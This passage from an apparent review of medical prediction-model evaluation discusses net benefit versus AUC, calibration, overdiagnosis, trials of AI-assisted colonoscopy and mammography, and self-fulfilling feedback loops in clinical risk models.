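A 10% cut-off includes the top two groups, which gives the counts in the previous example. The AUC is 0.82 for Model A and 0.78 for Model B. Model A is better at identifying patients at very high or very low risk, while Model B is better at separating the ones in between. If doctors accept only 45 false positives, Model A finds 50 heart attacks and Model B finds 25. If they accept 200, Model A finds about 68 and Model B finds 75. If they accept 500, Model A finds 95 and Model B finds 88. The ROC curves cross twice, so neither model is more informative in Blackwell's sense, and the better choice depends on the threshold.

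A decision curve shows this by plotting net benefit against the threshold for each model, alongside the curves for treating everyone and treating no one. These are three points on the curves for this example:

| Threshold | Model A | Model B | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.069 | 0.064 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0.047 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.039 | 0.025 | −0.125 |

Model B is better at thresholds between about 6% and 14%, and Model A is better on either side of that range. Researchers should decide which thresholds are reasonable before they look at the curves. Vickers and colleagues warn against finding the range where a model does best and then advising patients to use a threshold from it.

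The AUC gives weight even to thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues explain how it weights them, using a result by the statistician David Hand. If a model's predicted risks are correct, its AUC depends on the average harm from its errors, with each threshold weighted by how many patients the model places at that risk. About 40% of Model A's patients are in the 1% group, so about 40% of the weight in its AUC goes to a threshold of roughly 1%. Model B's AUC uses different weights because its predictions are different. Comparing the two AUCs therefore means valuing missed heart attacks and unnecessary treatments differently for each model, and neither valuation depends on the drug.

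The AUC is more useful when only a limited number of patients can be treated. A hospital with a limited number of intensive care beds needs to rank patients, and Flores and colleagues recommend the AUC for such cases if the number of beds isn't known in advance. Most treatment decisions don't have this limit, since giving one patient a statin doesn't prevent another from getting one.

Researchers still rely heavily on accuracy and the AUC. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, and the AUC at the third, a conference on health. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning* (2026) describes the same pattern in models for diagnosing appendicitis, whose developers seldom report net benefit. Decision curves are also rare for models that predict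 the risks of heart surgery, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026). A large comparison that included them found only a modest advantage for machine learning over the established risk score.

### When the predicted risks are wrong

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a badly calibrated model can have the same AUC as a well calibrated one. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing every prediction by ten. The AUC doesn't change, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would be told his risk was 4%, and would probably decline a biopsy.

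Smaller errors also matter. If Model B's predictions were a third of the true risks, its second group would appear to have a risk of 8% instead of 24%, and doctors using a 10% threshold would treat only the highest group. The net benefit would fall from 0.053 to 0.020, while the AUC would stay at 0.78. The model would still be better than treating everyone or no one, so a researcher who checked only those two comparisons might miss the problem. For this reason, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues argue in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that miscalibration can be harmful even in a model that beats both.

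Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, gives two conditions for a model to be better than no model. Using the model beats treating no one only if the event rate among the patients it flags is above the treatment threshold, and it beats treating everyone only if the event rate among the patients it doesn't flag is below that threshold. Suppose Model B's predictions were a sixth of the true risks and doctors used a 5% threshold. They would leave 930 patients untreated, and 75 of those (8%) would have heart attacks. Because 8% is above the threshold, treating everyone would be better than using the model.

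This has happened with real models. Nam and colleagues compared two models for predicting prostate cancer in men with elevated PSA, a blood protein that can indicate cancer. A 2023 paper, also titled *Decision curve analysis*, reports that the model with the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated. Vickers and colleagues add that one model in the study underestimated the risk of cancer, so it had a lower net benefit than giving every man a biopsy.

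Researchers can often correct miscalibration by adjusting the predictions with local data, as Hoessly notes, but ranking patients better usually requires new predictors or a new model.

### Objections to net benefit

Different patients have different thresholds. Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026), in *The continuous net benefit*, give the example of people with liver disease, for whom a statin may be worthwhile only at a higher risk of heart disease. Some patients also prefer to wait. If one model is better at every reasonable threshold, these differences don't affect which model to choose. But if reasonable thresholds ranged from 5% to 20% in the example above, the choice between Model A and Model B would depend on how many patients had each threshold.

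Averaging net benefit over patients' thresholds can give the wrong answer, because a threshold reflects only the ratio of harm to benefit, not how large they are. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues imagine two groups of equal size. In one, treatment does almost no good and almost no harm, and the threshold is 10%. In the other, the decision is a matter of life and death, and the threshold is 11%. Performance at 11% is clearly more important, but a plain average weights the two equally. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose a weighted average that accounts for the size of the harms and benefits, but someone still has to estimate the weights.

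Often nobody knows the benefits and harms well enough to set a threshold. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the threshold is unrelated to the real benefits and harms of the action. Vickers and colleagues reply that nobody could use the model then anyway, because a predicted risk of 40% doesn't help a doctor who doesn't know whether 40% is high. They are right that any decision implies some threshold, but doctors can and do act on a predicted risk without working one out. The net benefit at a threshold chosen by researchers may then be a poor guide to what happens to patients.

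Vickers and colleagues argue that statistical significance isn't important when choosing between options, since the best choice is the one with the highest expected benefit, even if the evidence for it is weak. Hoessly advises researchers to show the uncertainty in net benefit, because it varies by chance from sample to sample. Both can be right, since Vickers and colleagues address which model to use today, while Hoessly's advice helps in deciding whether to collect more data first. Model B's lead of 6 true positives per 1,000 comes from a sample with only 100 heart attacks, and a second sample of that size could easily give a different lead.

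The basic formula also leaves out the burden of the test itself. To include it, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people a doctor would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect, then subtracting one divided by that number from the net benefit. If Model B needed an extra scan and the doctor would test up to 100 people, its net benefit would fall from 0.053 to 0.043, below Model A's.

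A more basic problem is choosing the right comparison. Hoessly notes that once clinicians already use a model, a new one should be compared with that model instead of with treating everyone or no one. A new test should likewise be compared with clinicians' own judgment. With a 20% threshold and the trial's accuracy figures, Xpert's net benefit exceeds microscopy's by about 77 true positives per 1,000 patients. That calculation assumes doctors treat only patients who test positive. In the trial, they also treated many patients with negative smears, so the gain in treated cases was only about 17 per 1,000.

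## Finding more disease and preventing harm from it

Net benefit counts every true positive equally, which makes sense only if all the patients a test finds would gain about the same from treatment. The extra patients found by a more sensitive test often have smaller or slower-growing disease than those the older test would have found. Treatment may help these patients less, and it can't help those whose disease would never have harmed them.

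### Why the extra cases are often milder

A tumor usually grows for some time before it causes symptoms, and screening can find it early only during that period. Suppose equal numbers of people develop fast and slow tumors, and a test can detect fast tumors for one year before symptoms and slow ones for four. At any moment, four times as many people have a detectable slow tumor as a detectable fast one, so a single round of screening finds four slow tumors for every fast one. Epidemiologists call this overrepresentation of slow tumors length bias.

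A more sensitive test can strengthen the effect. If it detects tumors at half the size, it might find the fast ones three months earlier and the slow ones two years earlier. At a first screening, the extra cases would then include eight slow tumors for every fast one.

Lead time is how much earlier a test leads to a diagnosis. Without screening, a woman might notice a lump at 67 and die of breast cancer at 70. If screening finds the cancer when she is 63, and treatment doesn't change its course, she still dies at 70, but she lives seven years after her diagnosis instead of three. Survival measured from diagnosis would improve. Screening trials avoid this problem by comparing deaths among everyone in each group, including those never diagnosed.

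Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real abnormality that would never have harmed the patient, for instance because it would have taken 30 years to cause symptoms in someone with 15 years left to live. A pathologist who examines an overdiagnosed cancer under a microscope does see cancer, so an accuracy study counts it as a true positive, although the patient gets only the harms of treatment.

Doctors treat nearly everyone they diagnose, so they can't tell which patients would have been fine without treatment. Researchers can only estimate how many there are in a group. If a screened group still has more diagnosed cancers than an unscreened group many years after the screening ended, the excess is probably overdiagnosis. The excess is harder to measure in bowel screening, because removing polyps prevents some cancers and so hides part of it. *Estimation of overdiagnosis in colorectal cancer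 screening with sigmoidoscopy* (Wieszczy, Kaminski and colleagues, 2021) applied four models of polyp growth to data from two large randomized trials. The estimates of overdiagnosis depended heavily on how quickly polyps became cancer in each model.

### What detection software adds to a colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel, looks for polyps while withdrawing it, and removes any that could be harmful. A pathologist then checks which polyps are adenomas. Only some adenomas would ever become cancer. Advanced adenomas are at least 10 mm across or look more dangerous under the microscope. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

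Computer-aided detection software analyzes colonoscopy video during the procedure. One widely used product, GI Genius, draws a green box around anything that looks like a polyp and beeps, and the endoscopist decides whether to remove it. Spada, Cesaro and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Precancerous Colonic Lesions*, report that the developers of GI Genius trained and validated it on videos of 2,684 polyps and measured a per-polyp sensitivity of 99.7%. They also cite studies of patients who had two colonoscopies in a row, in which endoscopists missed about 26% of adenomas but only 9% of advanced ones. The software therefore has many more small adenomas to find than dangerous ones.

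The results of 44 randomized trials with more than 30,000 patients fit that expectation. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy summarizes them in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (2025).

| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma | 44.7% | 36.7% |
| Patients with at least one advanced lesion | 12.7% | 11.5% |
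| Patients with at least one non-neoplastic polyp (little or no cancer risk) | 34.0% | 28.8% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.13 | 0.12 |

In every 100 colonoscopies, the software led doctors to find about 22 more adenomas, of which about one (roughly 5%) was advanced. Without the software, 12 of every 65 adenomas (18%) were advanced. These figures are rough because the averages come from different subsets of the trials and the differences are small enough for rounding to matter.

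The gain in advanced lesions is probably real. The relative increase was 16% (interval 2% to 32%), but that measure also includes advanced sessile serrated lesions, flat polyps that are easy to miss and can become cancer. The pooled analysis that Hall described found no significant gain in advanced adenomas alone. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, analyzed each product separately and didn't find a significant gain either. A small true effect could easily produce all of these results.

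Two randomized trials from 2026 tested the software where doctors already found many adenomas. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,356 patients at four hospitals in Taiwan. Doctors found adenomas in 58.5% of patients with the software and 53.3% without it, a difference of 5.2 percentage points (interval −0.1 to 10.5). About three-quarters of the extra adenomas were 5 mm or smaller. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was almost the same (0.26 and 0.24).

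The small adenomas still affected follow-up, because guidelines tell doctors to bring people back sooner if they had more or larger adenomas. Under the US guidelines, 10.4% of the software group would return in three to five years, compared with 7.2% of the other group. The groups did not differ significantly in the share who would return in three years, the schedule for patients with more worrying findings.

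Spada and colleagues ran the other trial in an Italian program that offers colonoscopy to people with traces of blood in their stool. The software raised the adenoma detection rate from 59.8% to 67.6%, but doctors found advanced adenomas in 21.3% of patients in the software group and 20.5% in the control group. Of the 247 additional adenomas they removed in the software group, 238 were smaller than 5 mm. The interval for the difference in advanced adenomas was −4.3 to 6.1 percentage points, so the trial can't exclude a modest gain like the 1.2 points in the pooled results.

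Trials at expert centers may also overstate the effect in ordinary practice. Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, studied US Veterans Health Administration facilities, some of which were randomly selected to receive the software. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without it. The difference between these changes is about 5 points, compared with a gain of 8 in the pooled trials. Detection of cancers and other lesions didn't improve.

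*AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News) reports that the researchers had no data on polyp size or advanced lesions. Dominitz told the newspaper that no one knows whether finding the extra adenomas will mean fewer cancers, and that doctors might lose skill. The Veterans Health Administration still used the results, along with a survey of endoscopists, in deciding to buy the software for all its facilities.

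### From adenomas to cancers and deaths

Downes and colleagues found no data on later cancers or deaths for any of the products. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need more than a million people to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in deaths that the guideline panels expected, from 15 to 13 per 10,000.

The panels therefore relied on a microsimulation, a computer model that simulates what could happen to individual people over time. *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (Sultan et al., 2025), from the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA), used it to estimate that the software would lead to 11 fewer colorectal cancers, 2 fewer deaths from colorectal cancer and 635 more surveillance colonoscopies per 10,000 people. Surveillance colonoscopies are the repeat examinations that doctors recommend after removing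 adenomas.

The model's builders describe it in Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025), *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*. It works roughly as follows:

1. The researchers simulated 100,000 Europeans aged 60 to 69, using data from trials and screening registries to decide how many had adenomas or cancer.
2. They gave the simulated endoscopists a range of adenoma detection rates and raised those rates when the endoscopists used the software.
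3. They set people's risk of cancer over the next ten years according to the detection rate. The size of this link came from an observational study of endoscopists' detection rates and their patients' later cancers.
4. They used survival rates for each stage of cancer to estimate deaths, and guidelines on repeat examinations to estimate surveillance.

| Per 10,000 people over ten years | Without software | With software |
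|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancers | 82 | 71 |
| Cancers diagnosed after the colonoscopy | 34 | 23 |
| Deaths from colorectal cancer | 15 | 13 |
| People who need surveillance | 2,645 | 3,282 |

The whole reduction comes from cancers diagnosed after the colonoscopy, which fall by about a third. The number of other cancers is 48 in both columns, presumably because doctors find them at the first examination either way. For each cancer prevented, about 58 more people need surveillance.

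Hassan and colleagues' estimate of the change in cancers is very uncertain, with an interval from 43 fewer to 21 more per 10,000. For people who have a colonoscopy only after a positive stool test, they modeled a benefit of 5 fewer cancers per 10,000. The results were sensitive to the assumed effects of screening on cancer and of the software on detection.

The third step is the most doubtful. Patients of endoscopists with high detection rates do get fewer cancers afterwards. In a Taiwanese program described in *Interval Colorectal Cancers in a Fecal Immunochemical Test–Based Screening Program* (2025), 557 of 38,784 people (1.4%) got cancer after a colonoscopy at a hospital with a low detection rate, compared with 146 of 50,010 (0.3%) at a hospital with a high one. But detection rates rose over the years, so part of this gap could exist because later patients had less time to develop cancer.

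But a doctor who finds many adenomas is probably also careful in other ways, such as checking behind folds and insisting on a clean bowel. These habits also help with large, flat and dangerous lesions. The software raises the detection rate mainly by finding more tiny adenomas, so the same rise from software may protect patients less. However, a tiny adenoma may take more than ten years to become cancer, and the model covers only ten. If removing small adenomas prevents many cancers in the long run, the estimate of 11 per 10,000 could be too low. Current data are not enough to settle this, although the small gain in advanced adenomas suggests that the model more likely overestimates than underestimates the benefit in the first ten years.

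### Four readings of similar evidence

In 2025, three panels used the same microsimulation and largely the same trials but reached different conclusions. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), from a panel convened with The BMJ, made a weak recommendation against routine use. The European society made a weak recommendation in favor, but only for screening and surveillance. The AGA made no recommendation.

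A weak recommendation in this grading system means that benefits and harms are close or uncertain and well-informed patients could reasonably choose either way. The panels therefore disagreed less than their headlines suggest. Foroutan and colleagues judged the benefits small and very uncertain, while many patients would probably have more frequent colonoscopies. Most of the European panel gave more weight to the chance of avoiding cancer. Larry Kim, the AGA's president-elect, told GI & Hepatology News (article also carried by The Hospitalist, 2025) that values become critical when the evidence of benefit is uncertain, and that other bodies could reasonably decide either way.

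The panels found no studies of what patients think about this software, though, so they had to guess what most people would want. When the European panel's members had to choose, thirteen voted that most well-informed patients would favor the software and six voted that most would not. If the microsimulation is right, the panels needed to ask patients whether preventing one cancer is worth putting 58 more people under surveillance.

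NICE, which advises the health service in England, took a fourth approach in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026). It allowed hospitals to use six products for four years on the condition that the companies collect more evidence, including adenoma detection by size and the number of cancers diagnosed after colonoscopy. The American study of veterans couldn't provide either of these.

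### The 47% fall in interval cancers

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a screening examination that didn't find it and before the next is due. In May 2026, Muhammad Ali Butt and colleagues presented what looked like strong evidence that AI prevents interval cancers of the bowel. *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) describes their analysis of US health records. Among more than 1.5 million people who had a colonoscopy in 2015–2019, 0.21% were diagnosed with colorectal cancer 6 to 36 months later. In a matched group from 2022–2025, the figure was 0.11%, a 47% reduction.

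The researchers compared two periods, not patients with and without AI. Butt notes that hospitals were also running quality programs, paying more attention to detection targets and following new surveillance guidelines, and calls the result "a temporal association, and not causation". *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* (HMP Global, 2026) was less careful and presented the findings as a sign that better detection leads to meaningful clinical benefit.

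AI alone could hardly explain a fall of this size. If doctors used the software in half of the later colonoscopies, and it prevented a third of subsequent cancers, as in the microsimulation, the fall would be about 16%. In the Taiwanese program, cancers after colonoscopy fell by 70% between 2004 and 2018, from 3.46 to 1.04 per 1,000 person-years, before such software was in routine use.

The data have problems too. By the time of the conference, nobody who had a colonoscopy after May 2023 could have completed 36 months of follow-up. Unless the researchers corrected for this, they would have counted fewer cancers in the later group even if the risk had stayed the same. The records also show adenomas in only 1.8% of the earlier patients and 3.6% of the later ones. In the trials, doctors working without software found them in more than a third of patients. Most adenomas were evidently missing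 from the records, so the apparent doubling may partly reflect better record-keeping.

### Interval cancers in a mammography trial

The Swedish MASAI trial provides much better evidence on interval cancers because it randomized 105,934 women. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI software marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Earlier results showed that this reduced the number of readings by 44%.

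Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers within about two years, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table also gives the number of cancers found at screening, calculated from the sensitivity and the interval cancer rate.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
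| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Total, per 1,000 women | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

This non-inferiority trial was designed to show that the AI-supported method, which saves radiologists' time, does not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is just below 1.20, so the method passed. But the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the interval extends from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

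The interval cancers in the AI group also looked somewhat less dangerous. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers and the control group had 89, while 38 and 48, respectively, were larger than 2 cm or more locally advanced. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, and the numbers are small enough that the differences could be due to chance.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers. Finding an overdiagnosed cancer increases both the numerator and the denominator, so it raises sensitivity without helping anyone. If the AI group had found its 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and still had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement would have appeared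 even with no reduction in interval cancers.

Randomization should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so by the end of the two years doctors had diagnosed about 1.2 more per 1,000 in the AI group. Some of these extra cancers would have been found at a later screening or after it, and others would never have caused symptoms. The data so far can't show how many there are of each. The next round of screening should help, because doctors should find fewer cancers in the AI group if the AI mostly found them earlier.

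Interval cancers are a better surrogate than detection because finding a cancer that would never cause symptoms rarely prevents an interval cancer. Interval cancers also tend to grow quickly, since many become noticeable within two years of a mammogram that looked normal. A test that reduces them is therefore finding at least some clinically important tumors.

We still can't tell from a fall in interval cancers how many deaths the test prevents. Some women with an interval cancer would have recovered anyway, and others had cancer that had already spread when the mammogram was taken. If the difference in MASAI is real, AI prevents 21 interval cancers per 100,000 women. If a quarter of those women would have died and earlier treatment saved half of them, AI would prevent two or three deaths per 100,000. Finding the slower cancers early might prevent more deaths, but that benefit would take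 longer to appear. The interval cancer rate also doesn't measure the harm to women who have surgery or radiotherapy for a cancer that would never have caused them problems.

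## Predicting risk and knowing what treatment will do

Many medical models predict a patient's risk of an event such as death or a heart attack, and doctors use the predictions to decide whom to treat. A patient's risk without treatment is different from the treatment effect, which is how much treatment changes the patient's outcome. A model can therefore predict risk very well and still be a poor guide to who will benefit, though doctors usually assume that the patients at highest risk have the most to gain.

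Suppose a hospital has 2,000 patients and can treat 1,000 of them. Half of the patients have a 40% risk of dying, and the treatment does nothing for them. The other half have a 10% risk, which the treatment halves.

| Who gets the treatment | Deaths in the 40% group | Deaths in the 10% group | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| The 1,000 at highest risk | 400 | 100 | 0 |
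| 1,000 chosen by lottery | 400 | 75 | 25 |
| The 1,000 with the largest treatment effect | 400 | 50 | 50 |

The risk model in this example is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.70, but the hospital would do better by choosing patients for treatment at random. Net benefit would not show this, because it counts every true positive equally, even though the treatment does nothing for 400 of the 500 patients who would die.

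### Predictions assume that past care continues

A model trained on hospital records learns what happened to patients under the care they received. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model's predictions depend on doctors continuing to treat similar patients the same way. Suppose doctors always send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and most of them recover. A model trained on those records will assign these patients a low risk. If a doctor sends them home because of that prediction, the patients lose the care that made their risk low.

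To choose a treatment, a doctor needs to predict how the same patient would do with it and without it, but most models make only one of these predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that a model could satisfy every item on the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for endorsing risk models and still harm patients. Testing the model on new patients doesn't solve the problem, because the model will still be accurate if their doctors treat them as before.

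### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

If doctors do change their treatment, a harmful model can look better than it did before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in advanced lung cancer. Because radiotherapy has side effects, a clinic might reserve it for patients who are likely to live long enough to benefit. A model that predicts survival from tumor growth would correctly give patients with fast-growing tumors a worse prognosis, and the clinic would stop giving them radiotherapy. But these patients needed it most, because fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy.

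The numbers in the table are invented. The clinic used to treat all its patients, 1,000 with each kind of tumor. The last column is based on the opposite assumption, that radiotherapy was shortening the lives of patients with fast-growing tumors.

| | Everyone treated | Treatment stopped for fast tumors, where it was helping | Treatment stopped for fast tumors, where it was harming |
|---|---|---|---|
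| Slow tumors, alive at six months | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Fast tumors, alive at six months | 400 | 250 | 550 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

If radiotherapy was helping patients, the new policy causes 150 more deaths within six months, and the AUC rises because the patients the model predicted would do worse now do much worse. If radiotherapy was harming patients, the policy prevents 150 deaths and the AUC falls. Someone who monitored only the AUC would therefore keep the policy when it caused deaths and abandon it when it prevented them.

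Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a harmful treatment policy can raise a model's AUC without the treatment being unusual. In their simulations, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 even though the treatment helped patients on average. The AUC can also rise when patients benefit, as when a clinic that used to treat everyone stops giving low-risk patients a treatment that was harming them.

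In a simple setting, a researcher can tell from the change in AUC whether a policy helped, provided they also know who got the treatment before and whether the model predicts a good or a bad outcome. That setting has one yes-or-no patient characteristic, a clinic that used to treat everyone or no one, and a mix of patients that never changes. Real hospitals rarely meet these conditions.

Calibration is more informative. In the middle column, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast tumors will survive, but only 25% do. A calibration check would show that something had changed, but not whether the policy was the cause. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent patients. The new model would predict 25% survival, which would make withholding radiotherapy look even more sensible.

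Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to outcomes. Either the doctors didn't change anyone's treatment, or they changed it only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect. This happened at the hospital that treated the 1,000 patients at highest risk, where 40% of them died, exactly as the model predicted.

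Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, show how the error could grow over time. Their hypothetical example is a model that helps decide who gets ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body:

1. The model learns from past records that a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant has a 9% chance of survival.
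2. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to anyone with a chance below 10%, so the patient doesn't get it and dies.
3. Other transplant patients die in the same way, and their deaths enter the records.
4. Developers retrain the model on these records, and it now predicts a 0% chance of survival.

If ECMO improved in the meantime, nobody would find out that it could now save these patients, because none of them would receive it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, as a partial remedy. But hospital records often don't make clear to developers which outcomes those were.

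Doctors' predictions can also be self-fulfilling. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* examines 2,391 people who were in a coma after resuscitation, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. Experts who reviewed these deaths believed that 913 of the patients (64%) had some chance of recovery. However, the experts were also guessing, and the chance may have been small.

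A smaller German study is more reassuring about doctors' judgment. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients who were still in a coma after three days and whose doctors continued life support for at least four weeks. Single warning signs were sometimes wrong. For example, 5 of 29 patients who later did well had lost their pupil and corneal reflexes in the first week. Nobody with two or more warning signs did well, but only 33 patients in the study had good outcomes, so the true error rate could still be around 10%. The danger of a self-fulfilling prediction is probably greatest when doctors rely on one sign or one score.

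### When successful treatment makes a model look wrong

The opposite happens when doctors respond to a warning and prevent the event. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose 100 patients have a predicted risk of 40%, and prompt fluids and steroids halve it. Only 20 will have the event, so the model will appear to have predicted twice the true risk. A more effective treatment would make the model look even less accurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the similar example of a model that predicts hospital readmissions and so helps staff prevent them.

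A hospital might then abandon a useful model, or retrain it on the new data. Retraining could be dangerous, because the new model would predict a 20% risk for patients whose risk is 20% only if someone treats them quickly. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often clinicians follow the recommendations, since poor accuracy is more likely to be a sign of success if they usually do. But a model that overestimated risk would look the same, so a hospital would also need a comparison group to know which explanation is right.

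A fall in a model's accuracy can be hard to interpret, as with the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system. The developer reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for an early version, but outside researchers measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues raise the possibility that falls like this occur partly because doctors acted on the warnings. Another possible explanation, less favorable to the model, is that it had relied on doctors' suspicions from the start.

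### Models that learn what doctors already suspect

When doctors suspect sepsis, they order blood cultures and a test for lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. A model trained on hospital records can learn that patients with these orders often turn out to have sepsis, whatever the results. It will then predict sepsis accurately, but mostly in patients whose doctors already suspect it.

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, report evidence of this from the early Epic model. Its AUC was 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria. Excluding predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment reduced it to 0.47, no better than guessing. They also cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays, in which models that used only administrative data and records of staff activity came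 close to the published accuracy of models that used full records.

Standard checks don't catch this. Researchers look for data leakage, in which a model uses information that wouldn't have existed at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code. A test order passes that check because it is already in the record by then. Testing the model at another hospital may not help if doctors there order tests in the same way. Removing test orders from the model is only a partial solution, because a worried nurse may also measure a patient's blood pressure more often.

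Yang and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy before the first recorded sign of suspicion, and repeating the analysis with different definitions of that sign. An updated Epic model's AUC fell only slightly on such a test, from 0.82 to 0.92 overall to 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures, so not every model has the early model's problem. But a doctor may suspect sepsis long before ordering anything, and excluding later predictions also changes which patients are in the analysis, so the fall in AUC doesn't measure exactly how much the model relied on doctors' judgment.

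A sepsis model that depends on doctors already suspecting the disease can be accurate and still have almost no effect on patients, because its warnings rarely change what doctors do. It may also be less accurate where it could help most, on a busy ward where nobody has noticed the patient getting worse.

### When risk is a good guide to benefit

Doctors still have a good reason to treat high-risk patients first. Many treatments reduce risk by roughly the same proportion in everyone. A drug that cuts the risk of death by a quarter would prevent 10 deaths per 100 people at 40% risk, but only 1 per 100 people at 4% risk. Researchers call this risk magnification. If the proportional reduction and the treatment's harms are both the same for everyone, the best rule is to treat all patients above a certain risk. The 10% threshold for the heart attack drug discussed earlier depends on both assumptions.

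Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports that used data from 162 trials to look for differences in treatment effects. In 31 analyses, researchers grouped patients by predicted risk, and in 23 of these they reported that the effect differed between groups.

| Pattern | Analyses |
|---|---|
| Same proportional reduction at every risk level, so larger absolute gains at high risk | 13 |
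| Larger proportional reduction at high risk | 5 |
| Proportional benefit only at medium risk | 3 |
| Proportional benefit only at low risk | 2 |

Risk was therefore a fair guide to the benefit of treatment in 18 of the 23. In two trials of surgery for localized prostate cancer, for example, the proportional reduction in deaths was similar at all risk levels. So for the quarter of current patients at lowest risk, surgery would lower the 15-year risk of dying from the cancer by only about 0.2 percentage points.

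The exceptions were mostly treatments that couldn't help the sickest patients. Implanted defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, reduced deaths mainly among heart failure patients at intermediate risk. Full-dose heparin, a blood thinner, seemed to help lower-risk patients with COVID-19 and harm those already in intensive care. Selby and colleagues suggest that very high risk scores often reflect irreversible damage or other causes of death that the treatment can't prevent.

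Ranking patients by risk is therefore a reasonable default for deciding who should get an effective treatment, except when those at highest risk may be too ill to respond. A rule that withholds treatment from the highest-risk patients, as in the radiotherapy and ECMO examples, needs more evidence, because under risk magnification they would gain the most.

The evidence from outside medicine is weaker. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) used data from five randomized trials of interventions including grants to poor families, job training and acupuncture. In most of them, people at higher risk of a bad outcome seemed to benefit more, but the estimates were very uncertain, and there was no such trend for job training. Choosing people by risk tended to work better than choosing at random, but the difference was not statistically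 clear in any trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a model that predicted how long people would claim unemployment benefits. It was more accurate than earlier models, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much people gained from the program.

### Estimating treatment effects from trials

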